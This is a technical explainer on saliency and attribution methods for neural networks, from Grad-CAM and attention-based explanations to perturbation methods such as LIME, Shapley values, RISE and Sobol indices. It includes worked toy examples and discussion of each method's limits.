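The two maps can't overlap at this layer, because a weight that is positive for one unit is negative for the other. The subtraction matters in lower layers. Suppose input 1 gets all its activation from the elephant's part of the picture, input 3 gets all its activation from the zebra's part, and input 2 gets half from each. The plain map gives the elephant 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 and the zebra 1/3. The dual unit's map gives the zebra 1. Subtracting it leaves 2/3 for the elephant and −2/3 for the zebra, and the negative value is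 then set to 0.

The calculation still takes one backward pass after the top layer, because the walk's probabilities depend linearly on where it starts. Normalizing the probabilities is essential, and contrastive maps located objects much less accurately without it. Subtracting the dual unit's map doesn't work for gradient maps that show only the size of each derivative. The dual unit's gradient is the original with its signs reversed, so the two maps are identical and their difference is zero everywhere.

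A contrastive map is narrower than a plain one and usually keeps only the most distinctive part of an object. This helps in a crowded scene but makes the map a poor outline of a single large object. A contrastive map also can't remove context that favours the class. Zhang and colleagues list as failures a map for "sink" that highlighted the faucet and one for "skis" that highlighted the poles. They attribute both to objects that appear together in the training photographs. If so, the maps may have correctly shown what the network used.

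### What dropping inhibitory evidence costs

The walker in Excitation Backprop never follows a negative weight, so the map omits evidence against a class. If the third activation in the example rises from 1 to 4, the score falls from 2 to −1 and the network now rejects the class. Excitation Backprop still returns (1/3, 2/3, 0), while basic LRP returns (1, 2, −4), which shows what changed. Excitation Backprop's probabilities also add up to 1 whatever the score, so maps for a high-scoring class and a low-scoring class can be equally bright.

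The contrastive version doesn't restore this information, because it uses the negative weights to decide what to subtract and then deletes everything below zero. A doctor who wanted to know why a classifier had ruled out a tumour would have to look at the dual unit's own map.

Some networks also build a score by switching inhibition off, as the three-pixel network does with f = 1 − h. Its only connection to the output has a negative weight, so the walker cannot leave the output and the map is blank for every image. When a network computes the same function in the form ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the walker goes through the first ReLU and the white image gets (1/2, 1/2, 0). This divides the score fairly, which basic LRP does not do for either version. Like guided backpropagation, Excitation Backprop can give different maps for networks that compute the same function.

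### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses the last convolutional layer instead of tracing relevance through the whole network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing where in the image the filter responded. CAM only works on networks that average each of the last layer's feature maps to a single number and compute the class score as a weighted sum of these averages.

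Write A_k(p) for feature map k at grid position p, n for the number of positions and w_k for the weight that connects the map to the chosen class. Leaving out the bias, the score is

S = Σk w_k × (1/n) Σp A_k(p) = (1/n) Σp [Σk w_k × A_k(p)].

The second form only reorders the sums, but the part in square brackets now has one value for each grid position. Those values are the class activation map, M(p) = Σk w_k × A_k(p), and their average is the score. Suppose a 2 by 2 grid has one feature map (4, 0, 0, 0) with weight 3 and another (0, 0, 2, 2) with weight −1. Both feature maps average 1, so the score is 3 − 1 = 2. The class activation map is (12, 0, −2, −2), whose average is also 2.

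CAM divides the score exactly among the grid positions, but only in networks with this design. Other networks need rebuilding and usually retraining, and the map then explains the rebuilt network rather than the original.

Grad-CAM removes the restriction by taking the weights from the gradient. It computes the rate at which the score changes with every value in feature map k, and averages these rates over the grid to get a weight α_k:

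α_k = (1/n) Σp ∂S/∂A_k(p), and the map is ReLU(Σk α_k × A_k(p)).

In a CAM-style network, each of these rates is w_k / n, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM at 1/n of the scale, except that the final ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the 2 by 2 example, the ReLU would hide the two positions that counted against the class.

In other networks the averaging can cause errors. Suppose a feature map has two positions with values (5, 0), and the later layers compute the score as the left value minus the right. The score of 5 comes entirely from the left, but the rates are 1 and −1, so their average is 0 and the map is blank. Grad-CAM can also mark a position that doesn't affect the score. If the values are (5, 5) and the later layers use only the left one, the rates are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5 and Grad-CAM marks both positions equally.

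Several variants address these problems. LayerCAM weights each position by its own gradient, or by zero if that gradient is negative, which gives the correct answer in both of these examples. Grad-CAM++ also weights positions separately, to avoid highlighting only one of several similar objects. Score-CAM doesn't use gradients. It masks the photograph with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight, which takes one run of the network per feature map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The product looks much sharper, but some of the added detail may be edges copied from the photograph.

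### Why a 7 by 7 map cannot resolve small evidence

CAM and Grad-CAM maps look smooth because software has enlarged them. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature maps of common networks have only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 positions, so each number stands for a square of 32 by 32 or 16 by 16 pixels, respectively.

An X-ray at this size might have a hospital's text marker, 10 pixels wide, next to the edge of a lung. On a 7 by 7 grid, the marker and the lung's edge can easily fall into the same square, which gets a single value. Interpolation enlarges the map without adding any information, so the enlarged map shows a soft blob over both. A reader who expects the network to use the lung will think the map confirms this, even if the marker produced the entire score.

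A value's position on the grid is also only a rough guide to where its evidence was. Zhang and colleagues explain that units in higher layers draw on larger areas of the picture and locate features less precisely. The pixels that activated a unit may therefore lie well outside its own square. When Zhang and colleagues compared methods, they allowed a 15-pixel margin around each object to avoid penalizing CAM for its 7-pixel maps.

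Using an earlier layer gives a finer map. In GoogLeNet, the grid is 56 positions across after the first pooling layer, 14 after the third and 7 at the end. But earlier units detect simpler things, such as edges and colours. Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map makes less sense there, because an edge can support the class in one place and be irrelevant in another. Excitation Backprop handles earlier layers better because it assigns a separate probability to every unit.

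### Are attention weights an explanation?

Attention weights in transformers, and in the recurrent language networks that preceded them, can look like a ready-made attribution map. A typical recurrent classifier reads a text and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention module then gives every word a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the hidden states, so a word's weight appears to measure its importance.

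Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks that classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

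"Attention is not Explanation" compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with the change in output when the word was deleted. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Across the datasets, the average τ between attention and the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and deletion from 0.05 to 0.44. The gradient and deletion generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

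They then changed only the attention weights of trained networks. Randomly shuffling these weights often barely moved the prediction. They also searched for "adversarial" weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the network had put most weight on the word "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, with practically the same output.

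Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network mixes information between words before attention is applied, so a word's hidden state can contain information from the whole text. If the hidden states for "waste" and "was" both encode that the review is negative, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the prediction. Two findings fit this account. In simpler networks that process every word separately, τ between the attention weights and the gradient was between 0.48 and 0.84. When a recurrent network detected diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words are decisive, altering the weights did change the positive predictions.

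Jain and Wallace raise several of the study's limits themselves. Gradients and deletion don't provide ground truth about a network either, so disagreement with them doesn't prove that attention is wrong. Many irrelevant words may also lower τ by adding noise to the rankings. The network might never have produced the adversarial weights on its own, and a prediction can have more than one good explanation.

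### The reply and what it conceded

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlation but objected that the adversarial search had too much freedom. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. The search broke that link by replacing the weights separately for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single output.

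They proposed four tests of their own. In the simplest, they retrained the networks with equal weights on every word. This hardly affected accuracy on two sets of news texts, so attention had contributed almost nothing to it, and changing the attention weights could not show whether they explain the networks' decisions. They therefore dropped both datasets. They also trained eight copies of each network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It varied little for short film-review sentences but a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial results on those patients less striking.

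Another test used the attention weights to guide a much simpler network that sees each word in isolation. The table gives its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, for different sources of weights:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
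| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three of the four datasets and matched the adversary's weights on the fourth, anemia. They clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. But a word can help predict the label even if the original network didn't rely on it, so the test is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it first appears.

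The adversary in the bottom row comes from their fourth test, in which they trained a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions while moving its attention as far as possible from the first one's. Training the whole network restores the link between the parameters and the attention weights, and adversaries could still be found. On full film reviews, for example, an adversary matched the original's accuracy with substantially different attention, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

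Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether "explanation" means a plausible account or a faithful one, and that anyone looking for a single faithful account in attention weights should be cautious. On faithfulness, the two papers agree much more than their titles suggest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants a faithful ranking of the input words would use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. That seems the most useful response to the dispute, although a survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), still judged it unlikely to end soon.

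### From attention rollout to AttnLRP

The mixing problem is worse in a transformer, which has many attention layers. By the final layer, the token at one word's position may contain mostly information from other words. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, is meant to trace the mixing back to the input. It averages each layer's attention weights with an identity matrix, to account for the copy of each token that skips the attention step, and then multiplies the resulting matrices together.

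Suppose that in both layers of a small transformer, token A puts a weight of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on token B, while B attends only to itself. After these weights are averaged with the identity matrix, A keeps 0.6 of its own content and takes 0.4 from B in each layer. Over two layers, it keeps 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and takes the remaining 0.64 from B. Rollout therefore tracks where content could have come from, but not how the network used it. It ignores the content itself and the layers between attention steps. Its values are never negative and, like the raw weights, are the same for every class.

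LRP can take all of this into account, but attention breaks its conservation property. A transformer computes attention weights by multiplying one token's query by another token's key, then applying the softmax function so that the weights add up to 1. Unlike the weights of an ordinary layer, these change with the input, as do the scaling factors in the transformer's normalization layers.

According to *Playing the Network Backward*, a common solution is to treat the attention weights and scaling factors as fixed and pass relevance only through the content that the tokens exchange. This explains how the attended content produced the output, but not why the network attended to it. Suppose two tokens have equal attention weights and contents of 1 and 0, so the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. With fixed weights, the second token gets no relevance, even though deleting it would give the first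 token all the weight and double the output to 1.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended the rules to pass relevance through the softmax and the query–key product as well. Earlier LRP code for transformers also applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the layers between them, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). AttnLRP covers the whole network and takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on several language models and vision transformers and found it more faithful than the alternatives. In *Playing the Network Backward*, which comes partly from the same institute, AttnLRP also did best on a vision transformer in a test that removed the highlighted pixels, though other methods matched object outlines better.

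### AttnLRP on the failures of language models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to study why language models make mistakes on standard benchmarks. They took the score of the wrong token the model wrote, subtracted the score of a token that would have led it back towards the correct answer, and traced the difference back to the input. As in Zhang and colleagues' contrastive maps, evidence that favours both tokens equally cancels out. Positive relevance marks input tokens that pushed the model towards the error.

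For example, a user asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction should have had clearly negative relevance, since it is the reason not to write one. It had clearly negative relevance in the map for Qwen3-4B, a larger model in the same series, but not in the map for Qwen3-0.6B. The gradient map for Qwen3-0.6B mostly highlighted irrelevant words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

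The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little relevance on important tokens. On the instruction-following, coding and agent benchmarks, the input map alone revealed a pattern in most cases. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained even when the researchers traced relevance between layers. In one, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the 20th power, had written "1.4", and chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit, an arithmetic mistake that no token in the prompt caused.

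To check the maps, the researchers took 60 failures and masked the highest-ranked input tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP's ranking, 2.0 with an LRP variant that holds attention weights fixed, and 3.7 with the gradient's ranking. Both LRP methods succeeded in all 60 cases and the gradient in 96.7%. This is good evidence that LRP beats the plain gradient here, but the gap between the two LRP methods is too small to favour either. A case counted as a success if the model's first choice changed, even if the new choice was also wrong. The comparison included no random ranking, so it doesn't show how easily masking any token would have had the same effect.

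The study covers a narrow selection of failures. The researchers started with 926 and kept only those with an identifiable first wrong token and a replacement that led to a correct answer. Between 17.0% and 40.7% qualified, depending on the benchmark, which implies about 196 cases. However, an appendix described as covering all the usable cases from three of the benchmarks lists 57, while the same percentages imply about 145. Either way, the sample is small, and it leaves out errors that build up over many steps. The models that produced the failures had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

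Reading the maps also took judgement. Before two annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed on whether a map explained a failure in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards they agreed on 88% of 34 coding cases. The maps also omitted some of the largest values, because the researchers excluded special tokens before scaling the colours. One of these, the token that marks the start of the text, often receives a great deal of relevance whatever the text contains. In at least one mathematical error, however, tracing relevance between layers showed that this token and the model's internal biases accounted for most of the wrong preference, while the reasoning in the prompt contributed very little.

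## Black-box methods that change the input and watch the output

The most direct way to learn whether a network relies on part of a picture is to cover that part and run the network again.

### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier recognizes the object itself or just its surroundings by sliding a gray square across a photograph and recording the class score at each position. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but covering the wheel lowered the class score most. The strongest activation inside a network therefore doesn't always correspond to the part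 of the image that most affects the decision.

Neighbouring positions of the square overlap. In the version described in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020), a pixel's value is the average drop in score over all the squares that covered it. Petsiuk and colleagues, who compared occlusion with their own method, used a square 64 pixels wide and moved it in steps of 8 pixels. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 21 × 21 = 441 positions, each requiring a run of the network. In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) objects that the gray square is an arbitrary choice, since a blurred patch or a circle would do as well.

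A more serious problem is that occlusion changes only one place at a time. In the three-pixel network, f(x) = min(1, x1 + x2), the white image gets a map of (0, 0, 0), because the score stays at 1 as long as either of the first two pixels is white. Occlusion can also give too much credit. If the score is x1·x2, blackening either pixel lowers it from 1 to 0, so each pixel gets a credit of 1 and the map adds up to twice the score.

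Real pictures contain similar cases. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, give the example of a face. Covering one eye or the mouth may hardly change the score, but covering both may change it a lot. To detect this, a method has to hide several parts at once. The three-pixel image has only eight patterns of visible and hidden pixels, so a user could try them all. The score is 0 in the two patterns that hide both of the first two pixels, and 1 in the other six. A photograph has far too many patterns to try them all, and the methods below differ mainly in which ones they try and how they combine the scores.

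### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the network around one input with a much simpler function. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that works for images as follows:

1. Divide the picture into segments, which are connected patches of similar pixels (also called superpixels).
2. Make many copies of the picture, and gray out a random set of segments in each.
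3. Run the network on every copy and record the class score.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear function, g(z) = φ0 + φ1z1 + ... + φdzd, to the weighted scores. Here zi is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is hidden.

The coefficients φ1 to φd are the map. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a fixed number of segments (ten for the photographs in the paper) using the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors.

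Suppose that each pixel of the three-pixel image is a segment, and that LIME uses all eight patterns with equal weights. The average score is 1 when the first pixel is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden, so its coefficient is 0.5. The second pixel's coefficient is also 0.5. The third pixel's is 0, because the average score is 0.75 whether it is visible or not. The map is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the fair division of the score.

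However, the linear function fits poorly. Its constant is 0.25, so it predicts a score of 1.25 for the whole image, while the network gives 1. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a linear function may fail where the network is strongly nonlinear. They suggest measuring how well it fits the sampled copies and showing the result to the user.

The weights also affect the map. If each additional hidden pixel divides a copy's weight by four, the same eight patterns give (0.2, 0.2, 0). The faster the weights fall, the more the fit depends on copies with only one hidden pixel, and the closer the map gets to occlusion's (0, 0, 0). A user who accepts the software's default weights therefore chooses what the map measures, perhaps without noticing.

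For text, the segments are words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Some evidence can't appear in such a map. If a network labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia, no set of visible and hidden segments can express that, because the colour is spread over the whole picture.

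### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it. In a picture, the players are the segments. We start with every segment hidden, reveal them one by one in a random order, and credit each with the change in score when it appears. A segment's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

In the three-pixel network, whichever of the first two pixels appears first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so the map is again (0.5, 0.5, 0). The general formula for M segments groups the orders by the set S that is already visible when segment i appears:

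φi = ΣS [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

The first pixel has two nonzero terms, S = {} with a factor of 1/3 and S = {3} with a factor of 1/6, which add up to 1/2.

A picture with 50 segments has about 10^15 possible sets of segments, so users estimate the average from a random sample of orders. Each order takes up to one run per segment, so 100 orders take up to about 5,000 runs. If the first pixel comes before the second in six of ten sampled orders, the estimate is (0.6, 0.4, 0). The values still add up to the score because the credits within each order do, but the split varies from sample to sample. With 100 orders, the typical error in this example is about 0.05.

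In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) connected Shapley values to LIME by proving that a linear fit returns exact Shapley values if the weights follow a particular formula, and that LIME's usual weights do not follow it. The two methods agree on the three-pixel network only by coincidence. If each of the three pixels could produce the full score alone, the unweighted LIME fit would give each pixel 1/4, while the Shapley values would be 1/3.

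Lundberg and Lee's version, Kernel SHAP, requires an exact fit when the picture is fully visible and when it is fully hidden. Among the other patterns, it gives the most weight to those with very few or very many visible segments. With ten segments, a pattern with one or nine visible gets 70 times the weight of a pattern with five. LIME's weights, by contrast, keep falling as more of the picture is hidden. An earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), reported that a regression of this kind estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over sampled orders when the model was a nonlinear decision tree.

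### RISE

LIME's map can't be finer than its segments, and a segment may cut an object in the wrong place. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) uses random masks that ignore the picture's content. Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask in three steps:

1. Draw a coarse grid, usually 7 by 7, and switch each cell on with probability 1/2.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with smooth interpolation, so that the mask fades gradually between cells.
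3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, which shifts the mask by up to one cell (32 pixels) in each direction.

The coarse grid avoids switching single pixels on and off at random, which can disturb a network in unnatural ways. It also reduces the number of possible masks from 2^50,176 to 2^49. The smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges that the network might misidentify as objects, and the random shift keeps the map from being tied to one fixed grid.

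RISE multiplies the picture by each mask Mi, runs the network, and averages the masks using the class scores as weights. The value at pixel p is

R(p) = 1 / (N × E[M]) × Σi f(x ⊙ Mi) × Mi(p),

where N is the number of masks, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] is the average mask value, here 1/2. If masks only switch pixels on or off, R(p) estimates the average class score over the masks in which p is visible.

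If RISE uses each of the eight patterns once on the three-pixel network, the four patterns that show the first pixel all score 1, so that pixel's value is 1. The second pixel's value is 1 for the same reason. Of the four patterns that show the third pixel, three score 1 and the one that hides both other pixels scores 0, so the third pixel's value is 0.75. RISE's map is therefore (1, 1, 0.75), even though the network ignores the third pixel.

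This is because RISE never subtracts the average score with the pixel hidden. A pixel with no effect gets the average score over all masks, here 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from every value leaves (0.25, 0.25, 0), which is half the unweighted LIME map. The third pixel's raw value of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that it is three-quarters as important as the first. Only the differences between values within one map are meaningful, and a pixel that lowers the class score gets a value below the average score over all masks.

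This background level also depends on how much the masks hide. The map is (1, 1, 0.19) if they keep each pixel with probability 0.1, and (1, 1, 0.99) if they keep each pixel with probability 0.9. Two RISE maps made with different settings can look very different even if they rank the pixels identically.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose by experiment. Others have changed the settings considerably. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 6,000 masks on a 6 by 6 grid and keeps each cell with probability 0.1. At that rate, about 2% of the grids are entirely off, so roughly 135 of the 6,000 runs give the network a fully masked image. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, proposes a mask generator that prevents these wasted runs. In Sakowicz's experiments,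 grids coarser than 6 by 6 gave stable but imprecise maps, and grids finer than 12 by 12 gave noisy ones unless there were more than 10,000 masks.

RISE treats every network the same way, so it can also serve as a control for people with full access. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares maps made with each network's own internals to RISE maps from 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. If a white-box method does no better than RISE on a network, using the internals has not made the map more faithful. In *GeoXplain* (2026), Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues describe a similar check on Aurora, a weather-forecasting model. RISE and Integrated Gradients highlighted similar regions for a humidity forecast over Zurich, so those regions are less likely to have come only from the baseline chosen for Integrated Gradients.

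### D-RISE for object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around objects and labels them, so it has no single class score for RISE to use as a weight. It may propose hundreds of boxes, and the boxes move when part of the picture is masked. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) solved this with D-RISE, which weights each mask by how closely the best-matching box in the masked picture resembles the box the user wants to explain.

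The similarity between two boxes is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The second is the cosine similarity of their class probabilities. The third is the detector's confidence that the new box contains any object at all, if the detector reports one. For example, values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give a similarity of 0.68. If the box then moves until the overlap is 0.2, the similarity falls to 0.17 even though the label hasn't changed. D-RISE weights each mask by the highest similarity among the proposed boxes, then averages the masks as RISE does.

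The researchers mostly used 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid. One set of masked pictures is enough for every object in the photograph, so running the detector, the step that takes the most computation, doesn't have to be repeated for each object. Users can also draw a box around an object the detector missed and see which regions push the detector towards finding it. A gradient method can't do this because there is no output to trace back.

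Some of D-RISE's maps highlighted evidence outside the box, such as the poles for "skis" and the tap for "sink". Zhang and colleagues had listed nearly the same two examples as failures of contrastive Excitation Backprop. D-RISE found the same pattern in different networks by covering parts of the picture, which makes it more likely that networks use the poles and the tap.

### Sobol indices and HSIC

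Running the network thousands of times per picture takes a lot of computation, and two later methods are designed to get more information from each run. Both come from sensitivity analysis, which engineers and physicists use to find which inputs to a complicated simulation matter.

Fel and colleagues mask the image at random and use Sobol indices to divide the resulting variance in the score into parts caused by each region alone, by each pair of regions jointly, and so on. A region's first-order index is the share of the variance it causes alone, and its total index also includes every share it causes jointly with other regions.

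In the three-pixel network with on-off masks, the first and second pixels each cause a third of the variance on their own, and their interaction causes the rest. The first-order map is (1/3, 1/3, 0) and the total map is (2/3, 2/3, 0). We can tell from the difference between the maps that the first two pixels interact, which we couldn't tell from LIME or RISE. The third pixel gets zero in both maps, unlike in RISE.

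To estimate the total index of a region, the software compares pairs of masked pictures that differ only in that region. The estimate is half the average squared difference between their scores, divided by the variance of the score. With d regions and N masks in each set, this takes N × (d + 2) runs. Fel and colleagues used an 11 by 11 grid and N = 32, so one map took 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs. They drew the masks from a sequence designed to cover the possibilities more evenly than random draws, and let regions fade to intermediate brightness as well as switch on and off.

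Variance has no sign, so a Sobol map doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Fel and colleagues propose a signed version, which takes the sign from a simple occlusion test, and recommend it for pictures that contain several kinds of object. However, the signed version has the same weakness as occlusion. In the white three-pixel image, occlusion finds no change for any pixel, so every sign is zero, and multiplying by zero makes the map blank.

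The other method, from *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022), uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to measure how strongly the class score depends, in any way, on whether a patch is visible. The measure is zero if the two are independent. Every masked picture contributes to the estimate for every patch, whereas the Sobol estimate needs a separate batch of pictures for each region. Novello and colleagues used 764 or 1,536 runs on a 7 by 7 grid and got deletion scores at least as good as those of RISE. Like the Sobol indices, HSIC is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the score.

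HSIC can also measure the interaction between two patches. In a photograph of a puma, the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, had a value of 8.2, but the interaction between the left and right whiskers had a value of 9.2. A normal attribution map can't show this because it gives each patch only one number. Novello and colleagues picked the examples by hand, and note that not all pictures have significant interactions.

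### Learned masks

All of these methods generate masks without first determining which will be informative. A learned mask is instead found by searching for the one that best explains the decision. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) sets up two versions of this search. The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score drop sharply, while the preservation game looks for the smallest region sufficient to keep the score high.

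In the three-pixel network, the deletion game hides both of the first two pixels, while the preservation game can keep just one of them and hide everything else. Both answers are correct, but the deletion game finds pixels that make the score drop when hidden together, and the preservation game finds pixels that are enough to maintain it.

Despite "black boxes" in the title, the method needs gradients. For the deletion game, Fong and Vedaldi minimize

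λ × (amount hidden) + f(masked picture),

where λ sets the cost of hiding more. They adjust the mask in 300 small steps and use the network's gradient to choose each one, so a customer who can only submit pictures can't run it. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues point out that such methods count as "black-box" only in the sense that they work on any differentiable network. They reserve the term for methods that use no internal information at all.

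Gradients also bring back the saturation problem. Starting from the complete white image with λ = 0.1, hiding one pixel adds a penalty of 0.1 and leaves the score at 1, so the search never starts hiding pixels. Fong and Vedaldi instead start from a circular mask that already removes 99% of the score, and the search then uncovers whatever didn't need to be hidden.

A search can also find masks that exploit the network's quirks. In one photograph, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp marks to the sky and left in place the pole it should have deleted. Both masks lowered the score by adding something strange to the picture. To prevent this, the researchers learned the mask on a coarse grid, penalized abrupt changes in it, and shifted it slightly at random during the search. They also preferred blurring a region to filling it with a constant colour or noise,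 because blurring creates fewer sharp contrasts.

Newer methods search without gradients. The simplest is a greedy search, which tries every region alone, keeps the best, tries every remaining region together with it, and so on. For a picture cut into 64 regions, a complete ranking takes 64 + 63 + ... + 1 = 2,080 trials. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, point out that a greedy search can miss regions that matter only in combination, and that many users want just a small set of regions rather than a full ranking. Their method, TRACE, draws random masks with a fixed number of visible regions, keeps the masks with the highest scores, makes their visible regions more likely to appear in the next round, and repeats. It returns the best mask it has tried, which may not be the best possible.

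Gu and colleagues applied TRACE to two open models that answer questions about pictures, using the probability of the first word of the answer as the score. On questions where a model had reported an object that wasn't there, a single mask corrected the answer in 94% of cases for one model and 96% for the other. TRACE had evidently found regions that affect the mistake, although masks based on other regions might also have corrected the answers.

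### Queries, randomness and baselines

The table compares the methods in the settings described above, apart from the number of runs for Shapley values, which is an example.

| Method | Needs from the network | Runs per map | Random? | Usual baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Class score | 441 | No | Gray |
| LIME | Class score | 1,000–5,000 | Yes | Gray or an average colour |
| Shapley values, sampled | Class score | About 5,000 for 50 segments | Yes | Average or fixed values |
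| RISE | Class score | 4,000–8,000 | Yes | Black |
| D-RISE | Boxes and class probabilities | 5,000 | Yes | Black |
| Sobol | Class score | 3,936 | Slightly | Black |
| HSIC | Class score | 764 or 1,536 | Yes | Black |
| Learned mask | Gradients | 300, forward and backward | Slightly | Blur |

If an interface returns only the winning label, a user can still run LIME by recording 1 when the label stays the same and 0 when it changes, as Ribeiro and colleagues allow. Each query then gives less information, so the user needs more queries to build the map.

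The number of queries limits how much detail a map can show. A finer grid has more cells to tell apart, and halving the random error takes four times as many masks. At one cent per query, a RISE map with 8,000 masks would cost $80 and an HSIC map with 764 masks $7.64. A hospital that runs its own classifier avoids this fee, but computing time still matters because microscope slides are so large. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) suggests coarser masks for whole slides and advises researchers to report the number, size and spacing of the masks they used.

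RISE also gives different maps for the same picture from run to run, because its masks are random. With 32 masks on the three-pixel image, it ranks the ignored pixel above the first pixel in roughly one run in ten, but with 1,000 masks it almost never does.

Fel and colleagues measured how quickly maps of photographs stabilize by comparing the ranking of regions after a given number of runs with the ranking after 10,000. For RISE, the rank correlation was 0.65 after 1,000 runs and only 0.73 after 7,000. For the Sobol method, it was 0.8 after 1,000 and 0.97 after 7,000. Each method was compared with its own final map, so these figures measure stability, not correctness. Small differences between regions in a RISE map may therefore change when the method is repeated, even with thousands of masks. Fixing the random seed makes the map repeatable but doesn't remove the error, so repeating the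 method with new masks is a better check.

Taking more samples doesn't remove the influence of the baseline. If masking turns the three-pixel network's input pixels mid-gray instead of black, the score stays at 1 whichever pixels are masked. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values then return (0, 0, 0), and RISE returns (1, 1, 1). Black masks can't show whether a black region matters, because covering black with black changes nothing. Integrated Gradients has the same limitation with a black baseline.

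Even descriptions of LIME differ on what replaces a hidden segment. Ribeiro and colleagues gray it out, while Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as filling it with an average of neighbouring pixels. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) also mentions using the segment's own mean colour. With the mean colour, a segment of plain blue sky looks the same whether it is visible or hidden, so it gets no credit even if the network relies on the blue.

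The amount of input hidden at once can also affect how faithful the map is. On film reviews, Fel and colleagues found that deleting one word at a time gave more faithful rankings than their Sobol method, which removed about half of the words each time and often took out the few that decided the sentiment. When they removed a smaller share, the Sobol method did about as well as single-word deletion.

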